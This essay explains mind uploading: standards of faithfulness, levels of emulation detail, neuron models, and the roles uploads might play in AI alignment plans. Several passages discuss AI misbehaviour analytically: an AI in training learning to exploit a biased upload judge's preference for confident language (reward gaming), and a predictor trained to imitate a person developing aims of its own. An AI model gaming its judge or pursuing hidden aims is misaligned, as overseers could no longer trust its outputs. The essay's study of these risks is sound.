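# Mind uploading: what it requires, how to judge whether an upload is faithful, and the dangers of uploading too early

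## What a mind upload is and what would make it faithful

A mind upload is a running computer model of one particular person's brain, built from measurements of that brain and meant to think, remember and act as the person would. Neuroscientists more often use the broader term "whole brain emulation", which covers a computer model of any entire brain, whether a fly's or a human's, that reproduces the brain's internal workings at a stated level of detail.

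Science fiction has used the idea of mind uploading for decades. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned it into an engineering plan: scan a brain in fine detail, convert the scan into software, and run the software on hardware powerful enough for it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field's progress since then and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal. Nobody has uploaded a human being. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show single connections measures about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. In a University of Navarra survey of 2,657 neuroscientists, reported in Antena 3's *¿Podremos leer la mente?*, one in five expected that people will some day be able to transfer the activity of a mind to a computer.

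### The brain in outline

Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's signals. A neuron collects inputs along branching fibres. When the voltage across its membrane rises past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and runs down a single output fibre. Neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second at baseline, and some reach 10 to 20 or more when a task engages them.

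A spike reaches other neurons through synapses, the junctions between cells. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical that pushes the receiving neuron either towards firing or away from it. The size of this push is called the synapse's strength, and it differs between synapses. Strengths also change with use, and synapses form and disappear over a lifetime. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity, and most think they are the main physical basis of long-term memory. So a good part of what distinguishes one person's brain from another's probably lies in these small differences between synapses.

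An emulation may also have to reproduce some of the effects of neuromodulators and glia, but how much is unknown. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, alter the responses of many neurons at once instead of carrying one signal to one cell. Even a simple animal can have many kinds. The genome of *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 300 neurons, encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules, many of which act as neuromodulators. Glia, the brain's other main class of cells, insulate neurons, feed them and clear away spent chemicals. They also influence signalling at synapses.

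The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, with about 69 billion in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion in the cortex. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review article, also gives a figure of 84 billion non-neuronal cells, most of them glia. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced the neuron count to a study of four men's brains and calculated that such a small sample supports only an average between 73 and 99 billion. The only other count he found, of five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. This uncertainty hardly matters for uploading, because a scan would count the neurons in the brain being uploaded, and an error of a third does not change the scale of the job. Synapse counts are more uncertain, with estimates from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, or about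 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. It leaves out the functional parameters, which describe how each neuron and synapse behaves, such as how easily a neuron fires or how strongly a synapse affects the next cell. The worm *C. elegans* shows that this omission is serious. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that nobody has managed to emulate the activity of its nervous system.

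### Simulation and emulation

A simulation, in the sense that matters here, matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the inner processes that cause them. An emulation matches the outputs because it carries out the same inner processes. Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference in symbols. Treat the original as a system with a state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f under the inputs I, and which produces an output O through a function g:

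x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))  and  O(t) = g(x(t))

For a brain, x would be a very long list of values such as voltages and synaptic strengths, f would be the biology that updates the list, and O would be speech and movement. The model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the original if F is also the same rule as f once each state of the model is paired with exactly one state of the original.

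Taken literally, that standard is probably too strict for any brain. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until the two histories have nothing in common, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that as few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically. But brains function despite being full of random noise, so they suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation will then drift away from the original but stay within the range of what the original might have done. For example, if the person orders fish and the upload, given the same menu, orders soup, the upload can still be faithful, provided the person might as easily have ordered soup. If the upload habitually orders things the person would never eat, it has left that range.

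Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to explain why the inner processes matter. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory from the stored trace or report that there is none. The two differ because a diary contains far less information than one would need to work out the state of the writer's brain, so many different brains could have produced the same pages.

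The diary example is a thought experiment, and it slightly overstates how reliable human memory is. People also sincerely invent childhood memories, and a faithful upload of someone who does this would invent them too. But the upload's mistakes would arise in the same way as the person's, whereas the diary model's come from whatever usually follows such words in its training text. Years of messages and recordings would let a model imitate the person in a wider range of situations, but it would still have to guess at whatever the person never showed. A model trained only on words or behaviour is best called an imitation model, however good it gets.

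Both definitions require the inner processes to match only *at a chosen level of detail*. A model may emulate a brain neuron by neuron without representing the proteins inside each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven such levels, down to quantum interactions between molecules. Whether a given level is detailed enough to emulate a person is an empirical question.

### The minimum for an emulation

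Zanichelli and colleagues wanted a way to sort models into simulations and candidates for emulation, so they defined a "minimal brain emulation". As the State of Brain Emulation Report's *Research Report* (2025), its companion web page, summarises the conditions, the model must

- include approximately all the brain's neurons;
- rest on an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
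- treat each neuron as at least a "point neuron", a unit with no internal shape that adds up its inputs and fires;
- run on the timescale of spikes.

Zanichelli and colleagues say explicitly that meeting these conditions does not make a model accurate. They treat faithfulness as a separate, quantitative measure of how well the model's predictions match the biological original. Synaptic strengths are not on the list, so a model could satisfy every condition, have most of its strengths wrong, and behave unlike the person it was meant to copy. As worded, the summary also omits plasticity, so a minimal emulation of a person might be unable to form new memories.

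The word "whole" needs similar care. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. In a human, the remaining 10% is 8.6 billion neurons, more than half the number in the cortex. The web page is stricter and requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, which would make it harder to leave out one large region. Both thresholds are reasonable for comparing models of flies and fish, but neither was designed for human patients.

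### Ways of uploading

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) distinguishes several routes from brain to computer, mainly by what happens to the original brain. In destructive uploading, technicians preserve the brain, cut it into thin layers, record the neurons and connections in each layer and load the result into a model. Chalmers reports that many people expect this route to become feasible first. That expectation is consistent with current laboratory practice, since every complete connectome so far has come from a dead animal whose brain researchers fixed with chemicals and cut into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. After that, they cannot go back to the living brain for a measurement they missed.

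Nondestructive uploading would leave the person alive and unharmed alongside the upload. It would require a scanner that can record the activity of individual neurons and synapses from outside the head, and Chalmers did not foresee such technology in the near future. Current non-invasive methods such as functional MRI cannot resolve single neurons or spikes.

Gradual uploading replaces the brain a piece at a time. In the version Chalmers describes, a tiny hypothetical device attaches to one neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour, takes over its work, and then moves on to the next, until a computer does everything the neurons used to do. He regards this as the safest route for reasons that concern the person's survival rather than engineering.

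The last route, reconstructive uploading, starts from records such as brain scans and medical data (if there are any), genetic material, video, letters and friends' recollections. Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI might be able to reconstruct much of a person from these, because human brains are similar enough to rule out many possibilities. The diary argument applies fully here. If the records include a sufficiently detailed brain scan, reconstruction is one of the other routes carried out later. If they consist of words and pictures, the result is probably an imitation model. It could be very persuasive, which would make the difference harder for the family to notice.

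### Three questions in one word

People who ask whether an upload would be faithful may be asking whether it functions as the person did, whether it is conscious, or whether it is the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom's list of success criteria separates these questions and shows that an upload can function like the person to different degrees.

| Criterion | What the emulation must achieve | Question |
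|---|---|---|
| Functional brain emulation | Basic activity of the kind any brain of the species shows, such as deep sleep or waking | Function |
| Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species | Function |
| Individual brain emulation | Activity more like one particular brain's than any other's, with most of its memories and skills | Function |
| Social role-fit emulation | Acceptance in a role such as a job; at the limit, people who know the person cannot tell the difference | Function |
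| Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's | Consciousness |
| Personal identity emulation | Continuation of the original person | Identity |

The third row is a weaker standard than it looks, because an upload could resemble a woman poorly and still resemble her more than it resembles anyone else. Requiring it to keep "most" memories and skills helps, but leaves open which ones it may lose. Sandberg and Bostrom left the last three rows out of their technical analysis because they considered them poorly understood and hard to define in measurable terms.

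An answer to one question does not settle the others. Some philosophers hold that only living tissue can be conscious, and on their view an upload might behave exactly as the person did but experience nothing. Others, including Chalmers, think the right causal organisation is enough for consciousness. Whether the upload is the same person is a separate question. Chalmers imagines a twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule. The twin functions as he does and has the same kind of experiences, but Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin.

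The questions that matter depend on who is asking. A company that wants an engineer's skills may care only about function. Anyone deciding whether it is wrong to switch the upload off needs to know whether it is conscious. A person about to undergo destructive scanning in the hope of living on needs the answer to all three questions to be yes.

Even when an upload is judged only by how it functions, whether it is faithful enough depends on its use. Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate this with ordinary computers. An emulator can reproduce the result of a calculation without reproducing every step the old machine took, but it may have to model the electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect. The same should be true of brains. Clinicians hope to test neurological treatments on emulations, and for a drug against seizures, a model might serve well if it gets the spread of abnormal activity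 right, even if it has lost every memory of the patient's childhood. That model would be useless as a stand-in for the patient in a family decision. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, therefore starts by choosing a goal, which determines the resolution of the scan, the data to collect and the criteria for success.

There is no agreed standard for the most demanding goal, uploading a person. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT who builds AI tools for mapping brains, told the McGovern Institute that researchers don't agree on what "good enough" means. Some think recordings of a brain's activity would be enough to build the model, while others insist on accurate biophysics.

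## Why some plans for training AI call for uploads, and how exact those must be

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, want to use uploads. They expect AI systems to become too capable for people to supervise, and nobody knows how to write human values into a program. An upload would already have human values, and its operators could copy it, speed it up or restart it from a saved state. In some plans the upload does the work itself. In others it judges an AI's work during training, or is only part of a mathematical definition of the AI's goal. Because these roles differ, an error that ruins one plan may be harmless in another.

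### Uploads that do the work

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), Anders Sandberg and others questioned the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, about a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited money. The host argued that finishing alignment research before dangerous AI arrives seems to require either slowing AI down or making researchers more productive, and that uploading adds the option of running the same researchers faster. At ten times normal speed, a team would do ten years of work in one.

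In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) describes a different use for uploads. His company, Eon Systems, wants people to keep up with AI by becoming uploads that run faster than real time. He calls such an upload "aligned" because it would have the person's values, memories, relationships and moral intuitions.

Under both plans, an uploaded researcher has to learn things, remember them and build on them for months, and still want what she wanted at the start. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* requires the program to behave "truly as a human" even over long timescales, which is about the right standard for this use. Davidad doubted that his own plan would meet it. In the comments on the dialogue, he wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories.

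The commenters disagreed about how much such an upload could do. One imagined uploading a gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad just before the exam, and guessed that the upload would still do well. He recalled a medallist saying, roughly, that he thought hard and the answers suddenly appeared. Another replied that much of the figuring out had happened over weeks and months of study before the exam, and that an upload of the physicist Edward Witten in this condition would know a great deal of string theory but never write another groundbreaking paper. The second commenter has the stronger argument about research. AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, so exam skills alone are no longer a reason to upload anyone. Davidad was unsure, but thought such uploads might be enough if people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces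 that need little context, a hypothesis called Factored Cognition. He also said that he did not expect uploading to save the world even if the memory problem were solved, and that this was partly why he had stopped pursuing it.

Running uploads faster doesn't improve their judgement either. One participant guessed that a community of ordinary alignment researchers, given a hundred years, would settle on a plausible-sounding solution that fails and kills everyone. The uploads would also have to arrive before the AI they are meant to help with, and a commenter on *Digital people could make AI safer* thought there was only a small chance of that.

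### Uploads that judge

Developers already train language models on human judgements. People compare two answers and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An upload could replace the people, the reward model or both. Discussions of other plans mention similar ideas in passing. In the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), for instance, its author suggests running an emulation of someone for only twenty seconds, to warn her that she will soon regret the step of reasoning she is taking.

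The obvious reason not to use the living person is the number of questions. Suppose training takes 10 million judgements. A woman who makes one a minute for eight hours a day makes 480 a day, so she needs

10,000,000 / 480 ≈ 20,800 days, or 57 years

without a day off. If she works 230 days a year, she needs about 90 years. A hundred copies of her upload, each running at ten times her speed, make 480,000 judgements a day and finish in 21 days.

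But a thousand hired people would also finish in 21 days. A reward model reduces the work further by learning from a sample of judgements and predicting the rest. So the number of judgements is a reason to use an upload only if they must come from one particular person, or from a few people with a rare skill. Speed is a somewhat better reason. If an AI must wait for a verdict before its next step, a thousand people working in parallel can't deliver that verdict any sooner.

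An upload can also judge every question from the same state, which no human workforce can do. People remember the questions they have answered, and they get tired and bored. If the operators restore the upload to a saved state before each question, they can change one word and see whether that word alone changes the verdict. The memory problem, which might make davidad's researchers useless, would also do much less harm here, because a judge who loses everything at each reset has little use for long-term memory.

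An imitation model might do this job more cheaply. A developer could train one on some of the woman's past judgements and test it on others it had not seen. If it passes, there is little reason to scan her brain for questions of that kind. Unfamiliar questions are harder, because the model has to guess at anything her record doesn't cover, as with the diary, and a more capable AI will keep producing behaviour that nobody has judged before. One commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* reported surprisingly good results from "sideloading", in which a language model imitates a person from a very long written description, but gave no measurements. The essay's author replied, also without measurements, that neither prompting nor fine-tuning an existing model is likely to produce something that generalises properly.

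### Random error and shared bias

Suppose the upload gets 1% of its judgements wrong, or 100,000 out of 10 million. If these errors are random, they do little harm. Among 1,000 similar questions, about ten judgements will be wrong, in no consistent direction, and the AI in training can still learn the rule behind the other 990. For more important questions, the operators can ask all 100 copies and take the majority answer. If the copies err independently, the chance that more than half of them get the same question wrong is negligible.

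Now suppose that a flaw in the model makes every copy slightly too trusting of confident language, and that this reverses the verdict on 1% of questions. The number of errors is the same as before, but all the copies err on the same questions and in the same direction, so a vote on any of those questions goes 100 to 0 for the wrong answer. Let each copy's score be the correct score plus a shared bias b plus an independent random error with standard deviation s. The average of n copies is then off by b plus a random error with standard deviation s/√n. Averaging 100 copies reduces the random part to a tenth of its size but does not change b.

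The AI then learns to use more confident language because such language is rewarded. This makes the questions that fool the judge more common, so the share of wrong verdicts climbs above 1% even though the upload hasn't changed. Testing the upload only on the questions people asked before training began would miss this.

Copying can turn random errors into shared ones. If the operators start 100 copies from one saved state and give each the same random numbers, all 100 will make the same mistake. Averaging across copies reduces random errors only if each copy gets different random numbers.

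A perfect emulation would still have the person's biases. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points to earlier work on learning preferences from people who discount the future inconsistently and plan badly, and a faithful upload would do the same. A thousand hired judges share some of these faults, but others differ from person to person and partly cancel, which wouldn't happen with a thousand copies of one person. Developers who use uploads as judges should therefore upload many people rather than make many copies of one. They should also ask the originals to rejudge a sample of the questions, including recent ones. Comparing the judgments can expose errors that the emulation introduced, but not errors that the originals also make.

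### Uploads that define the goal

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, found a use for an upload that nobody would ever have to run. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that determines what is good instead of a list of good things. Christiano's procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Collect brain-imaging data from one person, and define H as the model of her that a brute-force search would find to explain the data.
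2. Define an environment T, in which H has unlimited computing power and can think for as long as she needs.
3. Define U as the number that H finally gives as her output.
4. Build an AI whose goal is to make U as large as possible.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this with defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition is exact, but n is very hard to compute. The AI would likewise have to reason about what H would conclude. People can already do a little of this. Most of us are confident that a decent person who thought for a thousand years would still give a low score to an AI that tortures people.

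It is less clear whether an AI could do the same. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, Christiano hoped that an AI as capable as a person would manage it, perhaps by realising that it could watch real people or ask them. To test this hope, another participant imagined replacing the imaging data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which the AI can't recover the data. An unlimited search could in principle still recover them, so the definition still picks out the same H and U. But the AI can no longer infer from the definition alone that torture is bad. It has to use what it knows about people from elsewhere, and its conclusion depends on connecting that knowledge with H correctly.

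No living person could fill this role, because the thinking may take centuries. That length also makes this the most demanding use of an upload. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that every simplification in the brain model becomes an ethical assumption. Hunger, for example, makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, which seems to be a reason to leave it out of the model. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, may also be a source of empathy, which is a reason to keep it in. A modeller can therefore settle part of the ethics while thinking she is making a technical choice, and the upload then reasons from that choice for hundreds of subjective years.

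Those years might also change H for reasons unrelated to modelling errors. A participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* pointed out that a person shut in a box for life to answer a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill, and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by making herself a pleasant place to work and creating colleagues. That would make her less lonely, but it would also give her more ways to go wrong. Small early choices about her surroundings could change everything that follows, and she could spend eternity on simulated pleasures. She would also have to guard against drift in her own values while designing a society that does the same, and the critics thought this was too hard for one person.

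A small error in H matters little if almost anyone who reflects for long enough reaches the same ethics, since a slightly wrong H will reach it too. Otherwise, two nearly identical versions of H could reach very different conclusions, and an AI that pushes hard towards the wrong one's U may produce a world that the right one would hate. There is little evidence for such agreement, since nobody has ever deliberated for five hundred years. The person an uploaded judge was copied from can recheck some of its verdicts, but nobody could check H's final conclusion without going through the same deliberation. Christiano did not regard the proposal as an adequate solution, and claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

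In *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson define an AI's goal through a person without modelling her brain. QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". A real person receives a block of data containing a question and later stores an answer on a computer. The mathematics locates the block within a description of the physical world and replaces it with a different question of the same length, such as a request for a good way of scoring actions. The answer she would then have stored defines the AI's goal. This counterfactual follows the real person forward under the laws of physics, so nobody has to decide how to model her hunger. The difficulties are instead finding the block of data among all possible worlds and guessing what she would have written.

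### The claim that alignment needs an upload

These plans treat an upload as one useful tool among others, but *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that perhaps nothing else will work.

It begins with what it calls an existence proof. Someone could in principle scan a human brain and run a faster emulation of it. The author expects that he and his emulation would look after each other and go on caring about the same family, friends and mathematical problems. If so, a more capable agent can be almost perfectly aligned with a less capable one. The essay proposes that this is essentially the only example, and splits the idea into claims about whether an upload is enough and whether it is needed:

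- *Weak upload sufficiency*: a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original.
- *Strong upload sufficiency*: near-perfect alignment between emulation and original is possible, even to the point where the emulation acts purely for the original's pre-upload wishes.
- *Weak upload necessity*: for a typical person, it is very difficult in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with her unless it is built, explicitly or implicitly, around an emulation of her.
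- *Strong upload necessity*: it is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation.

The author is confident of weak sufficiency and thinks the strong version roughly holds for some people but not all. An emulation under torture would probably turn against anyone, and an upload made once and then left alone would drift away from its original. He finds strong necessity plausible but says he knows of no airtight mathematical argument on either side. The term "existence proof" overstates the opening step, which rests on one man's prediction of how he would treat a copy of himself in a situation nobody has ever been in.

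He believes in necessity mainly because a person's values may be about as complex as her whole mind, in which case the only way to find out exactly what she values is to run the mind. He accepts some possible exceptions. Two thoroughly selfless altruists might be aligned without being copies of each other, and people could safely use some of a confined superintelligence's work, such as proofs of theorems that they check by machine. The word "implicitly" makes weak necessity hard to test. If an AI learned a woman's preferences by watching her and served her well, anyone who believes in necessity could say that its internal model of her must have become an emulation. A commenter objected that any powerful AI would build an accurate model of the people around it, whatever its goals. The author replied that the claim concerns AI that uses such a model as the core of its decisions.

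The essay's title comes from its suggestion that people who can't yet scan a brain can train a neural network to imitate a person so well that it becomes an emulation of her. The usual method is to record what she does in many situations and reward the network for predicting her actions. But predicting her is harder than behaving like her. A program that behaves like her needs only to do one thing she might have done, while one that predicts her has to assign a probability to each of her possible actions, which could take a great many runs of a simulation. Training therefore favours something more capable than the person, which may have aims of its own. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared it to an alien actress who has to be smarter than the human she plays.

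The author proposes making the prediction easier by giving the network recordings of the person's brain and body. If the recordings nearly determine her next action, predicting her takes no more computation than simulating her, and the alien actress loses her advantage. But the network could then read off a choice she has already made. To prevent this, the trainers supply older and older recordings, so that the network has to work out how she gets from one brain state to the next. He also wants the network to start from scratch instead of from a large existing model, so that if the precautions fail, the result will probably not begin much smarter than a human.

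These steps conflict. Brains are noisy, so an older recording leaves more than one action possible. The network then has to estimate probabilities again, which the recordings were meant to make unnecessary.

The author considers screening off the outside world the biggest obstacle. Suppose the woman is answering email, and the network has a recording of her brain from one minute ago. If a colleague's message arrived within that minute, her reply depends on it, but the recording contains no trace of it. To predict the reply, the network has to guess what the colleague wrote, which means modelling him and the news he was reacting to. The network is then learning to predict both the woman and the world around her. To prevent this, the trainers must record everything that reaches her senses and give it to the network, or keep her somewhere nothing unrecorded can reach her. The author says that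 this will require a very carefully constructed environment, and that he doesn't know how difficult it is in practice.

Even successful training may not produce an emulation in the strict sense, because the network may reach her actions through different inner processes. Davidad made a similar point in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, arguing that a network trained on brain activity gets more information about how a person thinks than one trained on words, but may still go wrong in situations unlike those it learned from. He saw a real difference only where researchers measure the physical parts that produce the activity and deduce the behaviour from those, which is the reason to scan a brain in detail rather than only record its activity.

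### Whether people are safe to copy

All these plans assume that a faithful copy of a human would be safe with the powers they give it. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of essays on AI and ethics, argues that it would not be. Humans, including Joseph Stalin, have human values, but they are not aligned with one another, which is why they need locks and police. According to the essay, an aligned agent would have no interests of its own and would want only what is best for the people it serves, a standard that even devoted parents don't meet. The essay concludes that the usual order is backwards, and that people will need aligned AI to keep uploads in check. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad question more broadly whether human preferences should be the target at all, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

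None of this refutes upload sufficiency, which concerns only the upload and its original. An upload of Stalin might serve Stalin very well. Andregg's use of "aligned" has the same limit, because an upload with your values is aligned with you, and how it treats other people depends on whether you are nice.

Choosing a decent person to upload helps less than it seems to. Her record comes from a life with ordinary human powers, among people who could stop her, so it is weak evidence of how she would behave while thinking ten times faster than everyone around her and able to copy herself. Her upload could be perfectly faithful and still be corrupted by power, because the same power would have corrupted her. One commenter on *3. Uploading* suggested editing and controlling an upload until it was safe, though he himself called the idea dystopian. An upload edited that heavily is no longer a faithful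 copy, so the argument that it will share the person's values no longer applies.

Her values may also change with time. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* thought that a much faster copy of himself would quickly diverge from him. The author replied that people usually endorse the way their values change, and that he feels protective of the man he was ten or fifteen years ago. But people naturally approve of their present values, since they judge by them. His protectiveness toward his younger self is better evidence, though it supports only weak sufficiency.

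The proponents' best replies compare uploads with other AI. Sandberg argued that people know roughly how human minds work and can recognise the signs when one goes wrong, which is much less true of an artificial network. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes choosing the first uploads carefully and uploading more than ten people, eventually perhaps everyone. If some uploads turn out to be evil, the others can band together and enforce norms, as people do now. The paper considers this a much smaller risk than unaligned AI, while *3. Uploading* judges uploading without aligned AI to be the more dangerous of the two. Banding together works among people of roughly equal power, so the reply depends on no upload becoming much more powerful than the rest.

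## How much of the brain has to be copied

Anyone planning an upload has to choose a level of detail between individual atoms and whole brain regions. The level of detail is the smallest kind of component that the model represents separately. A copy of every atom in a woman's brain would presumably behave as she does, but no foreseeable computer could run it. A model of the average activity in each brain region would need little computing power but would lose nearly everything that distinguishes her from other people.

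### Eleven levels

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their eleven levels from a list that John Fiala introduced at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. From level 4 down, each level includes everything in the one above it and adds finer detail. The estimates are for one human brain running in real time.

| Level | What the model represents | Storage (terabytes) | Computing (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
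| 1. Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in early AI | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | no estimate |
| 3. Analogue network population | Groups of neurons and their average activity | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Single neurons, their spikes and the state of their synapses | 8,000 | 10^18 |
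| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron, and the effects of modulation | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules cells make and use | 1 million | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active | 10 million | 10^26 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together | 100 million | 10^27 |
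| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those complexes are | 1 billion | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and movement of each molecule | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^43 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | no estimate | no estimate |

The level 4 figures assume 10^15 synapses, the top of the usual range, each needing eight bytes of storage and ten operations, repeated a thousand times a second. Those inputs give 10^19 operations per second, not the stated 10^18. This looks like a slip, but it matters little in estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom called debatable.

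Going down to level 5 barely changes the storage required but multiplies the computing by 10,000. The model divides each neuron into about 10,000 small compartments and recalculates the voltage and currents in each 10,000 times a second. Level 6 adds about a hundred chemicals per compartment. At level 7 the model can represent a cell switching genes on and off, which neurons have to do to make some changes last.

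In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants settled on levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9 until researchers learned what they could safely leave out. Fiala thought a model needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, but probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels and cell chemistry contribute to the brain's computing. If he is right, and if the chemistry works much the same way in everyone, only the coarser detail has to come from the person being uploaded, and researchers could work out the rest from other brains. But some participants thought individual differences go down to at least level 5.

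Newer estimates have lowered the computing requirements of the simpler models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a mouse brain needs 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, 86 billion of them would need between 2.6 × 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second and 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes. Both ranges are below the 2008 estimates for level 4, though human neurons would need more if they have more synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing speed to be a more serious problem than memory, but memory is now the tighter limit. A single modern graphics chip can do the arithmetic for a simplified mouse brain, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and the chip has at most 288 gigabytes.

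The computing requirements at levels 5 and 6 remain much less certain, because they depend on how many compartments a neuron needs and how many variables a synapse needs. Sandberg and Bostrom had no firm estimate, but they thought a single strength per synapse was very likely too simple and that a handful of variables would cover most of what experimenters had observed.

### Three models of a neuron

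In practice, choosing between levels 4 and 5 means choosing equations for the neuron. One of the simplest that produces spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I(t)

Here V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, t is time, and dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes. V_rest is the voltage the membrane returns to when no current arrives. I(t) is the current arriving from synapses, and R is the membrane's resistance, so R times I is how far a steady current would eventually push the voltage above rest. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage responds to current and decays back to rest. It equals R times the membrane's capacitance, a measure of how much charge the membrane stores. The model also includes a rule for spikes. When V reaches a threshold, V_th, the neuron fires a spike and V drops to a reset value, V_reset.

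Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts, fires at −50, resets to −70 and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A steady input worth 15 millivolts pushes it towards −55, where it stays without firing. A steady input worth 30 millivolts pushes it towards −40, so it reaches the threshold and resets about every 22 milliseconds, firing about 45 times a second.

In this model, a rule added by the modeller produces the spike. In the model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, the spike results from the behaviour of the cell's ion channels. Sodium channels open as the voltage rises and let in current that raises it further. They then close while potassium channels open and bring the voltage back down. Three extra variables represent how far these channels have opened or closed. The threshold, the shape of the spike and the short recovery period afterwards all follow from the equations,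 so they can change when the chemistry does. For example, a modeller can represent a drug that blocks sodium channels by reducing the sodium current, which the simpler model doesn't include.

The extra realism requires a lot of computation. Calculating one spike took eight hours on a hand-cranked machine in Hodgkin and Huxley's day. In a comparison by Eugene Izhikevich, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond and reproduces 19 features of real firing, while integrate-and-fire takes 5 operations and reproduces 3 features. Izhikevich's own model reproduces 21 features with two variables and 13 operations, because he kept the mathematical pattern of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations and discarded the ion channels. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to leave detail out, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that accurate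 runs of his model can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond, which removes much of its computational advantage.

In their basic forms, all these models treat the neuron as a single point. A many-compartment model divides the neuron's branches into short segments, gives each segment its own voltage and channels, and lets current flow between neighbours. In such a model, two inputs that arrive together on one branch can set off a local spike there, while the same inputs on separate branches do not. A point neuron would add them the same way in both cases. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that two to five compartments are enough in many situations, far fewer than the 10,000 in Sandberg and Bostrom's budget.

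Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that errors grow gradually as a modeller merges compartments, so there is no obvious place to stop. The number of compartments needed also depends on the inputs used to test the simplified neuron. A version that passes with simple inputs may fail with the more varied ones it would receive in a working brain.

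### The case for stopping at neurons and synapses

Events at a large scale often don't depend on the details of events at a smaller one, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. For example, a programmer can predict what software will do without knowing the voltage on each wire in the chip. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so nobody can predict their large-scale motion without simulating the small scale too. If the brain has a level below which the details don't affect what happens above it, copying everything down to that level is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if there is no such level, whole brain emulation cannot work.

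Several facts suggest that an upload need not copy every detail of the brain. Ion channels open and close partly at random, and the small number of molecules inside a synapse makes its chemistry noisy, but people can still think. People also lose neurons as they age without becoming someone else. Some people's brain activity stopped altogether after they nearly drowned in cold water, and they recovered with their identity intact, so it seems unnecessary to copy the brain's exact electrical state at one moment.

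These facts show that brains tolerate random disturbances, but leaving a mechanism out of a model causes a systematic error, which pushes many neurons in the same direction and so doesn't average out. For example, a brain can cope with small fluctuations in dopamine and still fail if dopamine has no effect anywhere.

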